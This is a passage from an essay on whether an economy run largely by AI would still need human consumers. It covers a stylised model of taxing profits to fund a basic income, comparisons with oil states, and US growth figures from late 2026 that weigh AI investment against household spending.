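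AI then replaces the skilled staff. This cuts the owners' costs, but it also removes the middle class that bought the more luxurious goods. Everyone now has the same income: a basic wage *l* plus a state payment, which the government funds by taxing profits at a rate *t*. The number of goods that workers can afford is

goods = *l* / (*c*<sub>O</sub>(1 − *t*) + *c*<sub>N</sub>*t*)

A higher tax increases this number, because workers spend the payment on further goods, the owners of those goods earn profits, and the government taxes them in turn. With an invented wage of 10, an old cost of 1 and a modern cost of 0.5, the formula gives:

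| Tax on profits | Goods workers can afford | Owner's profit per unit sold, after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 46% | 13 | 0.27 |
| 80% | about 17 | 0.10 |

The owner who makes the eighth good wants no tax because workers can already afford his product, while the owner who makes the thirteenth wants a 46% tax because workers would buy none of his at any lower rate. Reuther's reassurance therefore holds for makers of luxuries but not for makers of necessities.

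The result depends on who has political power. If a maker of luxuries sets policy, he chooses a basic income just large enough for workers to buy his good. If the state cannot collect that much tax, he prefers to block AI and keep the skilled jobs. If owners instead compete to buy influence over policy, makers of necessities have more customers and can outbid the others. When lobbying also sets the tax rate, they get it cut to zero.

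Saint-Paul's assumptions probably overstate how much owners need the public. He treats owners' purchases as negligible because there are few owners and they spread their spending over a vast range of goods. He also assumes that the factories in his model still need unskilled workers, who therefore earn a wage. Neither assumption fits the economy that Drago and Laine fear, in which owners order spacecraft or data centres and firms need almost no human labour. The model is more useful for a partly automated economy, where it suggests that owners will disagree about redistribution and that those who favour it may lose.

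### Votes, law and cheap provision

Governments already support many people who do not work, and most governments do not do this to raise output. A right to vote or a legal claim to a pension can outlast the economic conditions that produced it. Oil states offer some evidence, since their revenue depends little on most citizens' work.

Drago and Laine describe how Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, had a single ruler for decades, and later earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think such differences reflect how far rulers believe they must buy support to stay in power.

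Norway did better than either. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its citizens kept control of the government. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that political institutions can protect people whose work the state does not need, if those institutions are strong before the money arrives.

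But oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed nobody. Kulveit and colleagues think elections would gradually lose their force. They add that state payments could make matters worse, because citizens living on them would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. But the owners of AI companies would also rely on the law. Mao notes that a share certificate is worth something only while courts and officials respect it. Owners therefore have some reason to keep a legal system that protects other people's claims too, though they might still rewrite the parts that protect only the poor.

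Wealth could leave rulers with little to gain from suppressing consumption. Stalin's government could not have given peasants a good diet in 1932 without giving up much of its investment. In the last column of the floor example, however, the rulers gain only 4.5% of output by abandoning nine tenths of the population. A little sympathy or a small fear of revolt would outweigh that gain.

Drago and Laine object that states compete, so one that pays a basic income could fall behind one that invests the money. To estimate the handicap in the example, suppose two states each start with an output of 1,000, and each unit they invest adds 0.25 to yearly output. One invests 60% of its output each year. The other sets aside the same share but spends 50 a year of it on feeding its people. After twenty years the second state's output is about 8% smaller. That might matter in an arms race between close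 rivals, but it is a weak reason to let people starve. The gap would be much larger if necessities had become ten times as expensive.

Cheap goods and services would protect people's living standards without restoring their influence. Someone with a generous allowance and well-stocked shops to spend it in has what Rothenberg calls freedom of choice, but if household spending is 5% of the economy, other people's decisions determine nearly everything the economy builds. Relative disempowerment is therefore easier to reconcile with the objections than absolute disempowerment.

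### The American economy in late 2026

Mao lists signs that an economy is ceasing to need consumers: high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth, a falling household consumption share, and rising profits from sales between businesses. The United States is the obvious place to look for them, because so much AI investment happens there. These are annual growth rates for the third quarter of 2026, after inflation:

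| | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Household consumption | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Information-processing equipment | 37.4% | |
| Software | 9.6% | |
| Housing investment | −3.3% | |

The revised figures and both equipment estimates come from The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), and the other first estimates come from Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

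Households still buy most of what the country produces. Their spending was 67.7% of GDP in mid-2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, and more than two thirds in late 2026, according to The Standard. The share has not collapsed as it did in the war economy, when it fell from 62.7% in 1941 to under 54% a year later. If it has barely changed since 2024, household spending supplied about 2.8 percentage points of the 4.3% growth.

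The contribution of AI is harder to measure, because the official accounts have no separate category for it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software together made up about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates what AI added to American output, because firms imported much of the equipment. The two categories also include ordinary office computers and programs but exclude data-centre buildings.

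AI played a smaller role in growth in the third quarter of 2026, by a rough calculation. If AI-related equipment and software each make up about 2% of GDP, their growth contributed a little under 1 percentage point of the 3.4% GDP growth in the first estimate, before subtracting imports. Household consumption contributed about 2.6 points. The equipment has probably grown to more than 2% of GDP, which would raise its contribution somewhat, but not above that of consumption.

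Mao's other signs are mostly missing too. Layoffs were historically low and inflation was still a concern. Profits rose, but the totals do not show how much came from sales between businesses.

The National Memo puts growth in the total wage bill at only 0.6% over the year after inflation, far too little to explain the rise in spending. Richer households were spending gains from the stock market, which AI companies had helped to push up, and others were saving less. A country's household consumption share can therefore stay high while spending shifts towards people who own stocks, and the share alone would not reveal the shift. A fall in AI stocks could also cut consumption and investment together.

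AI may already be competing with households in housing. Home building has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres are crowding out home building, while Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, because heavy borrowing to build data centres may have helped raise interest rates. The consumption share does not show this loss, because new homes count as investment.

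AI companies still depend on human consumers, directly or indirectly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in late 2024 that about three quarters of its revenue came from consumer subscriptions. Anthropic said in 2025 that businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue. Both companies have grown enormously since then, so these proportions may be out of date. The companies that build the largest data centres also earn much of their money from the public. In 2024 advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue and about three quarters of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's owner, and most advertisers are trying to sell to households.

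AI firms that sell to businesses can still depend on household spending. When an insurer pays for AI to handle claims, it recovers the cost from the people who buy its policies. In the loop that Mao and Drago and Laine describe, AI companies would buy chips, power and software to make more AI, with no household paying at the end of the chain. Part of the present boom looks like this, because companies are building data centres well before they have the revenue to pay for them. But their investors expect customers to come, and The Standard reports that investors had begun to question what AI companies were worth.

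Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A similar dependence on AI companies would show that a government needed its citizens' wages less, even if they were still consuming.
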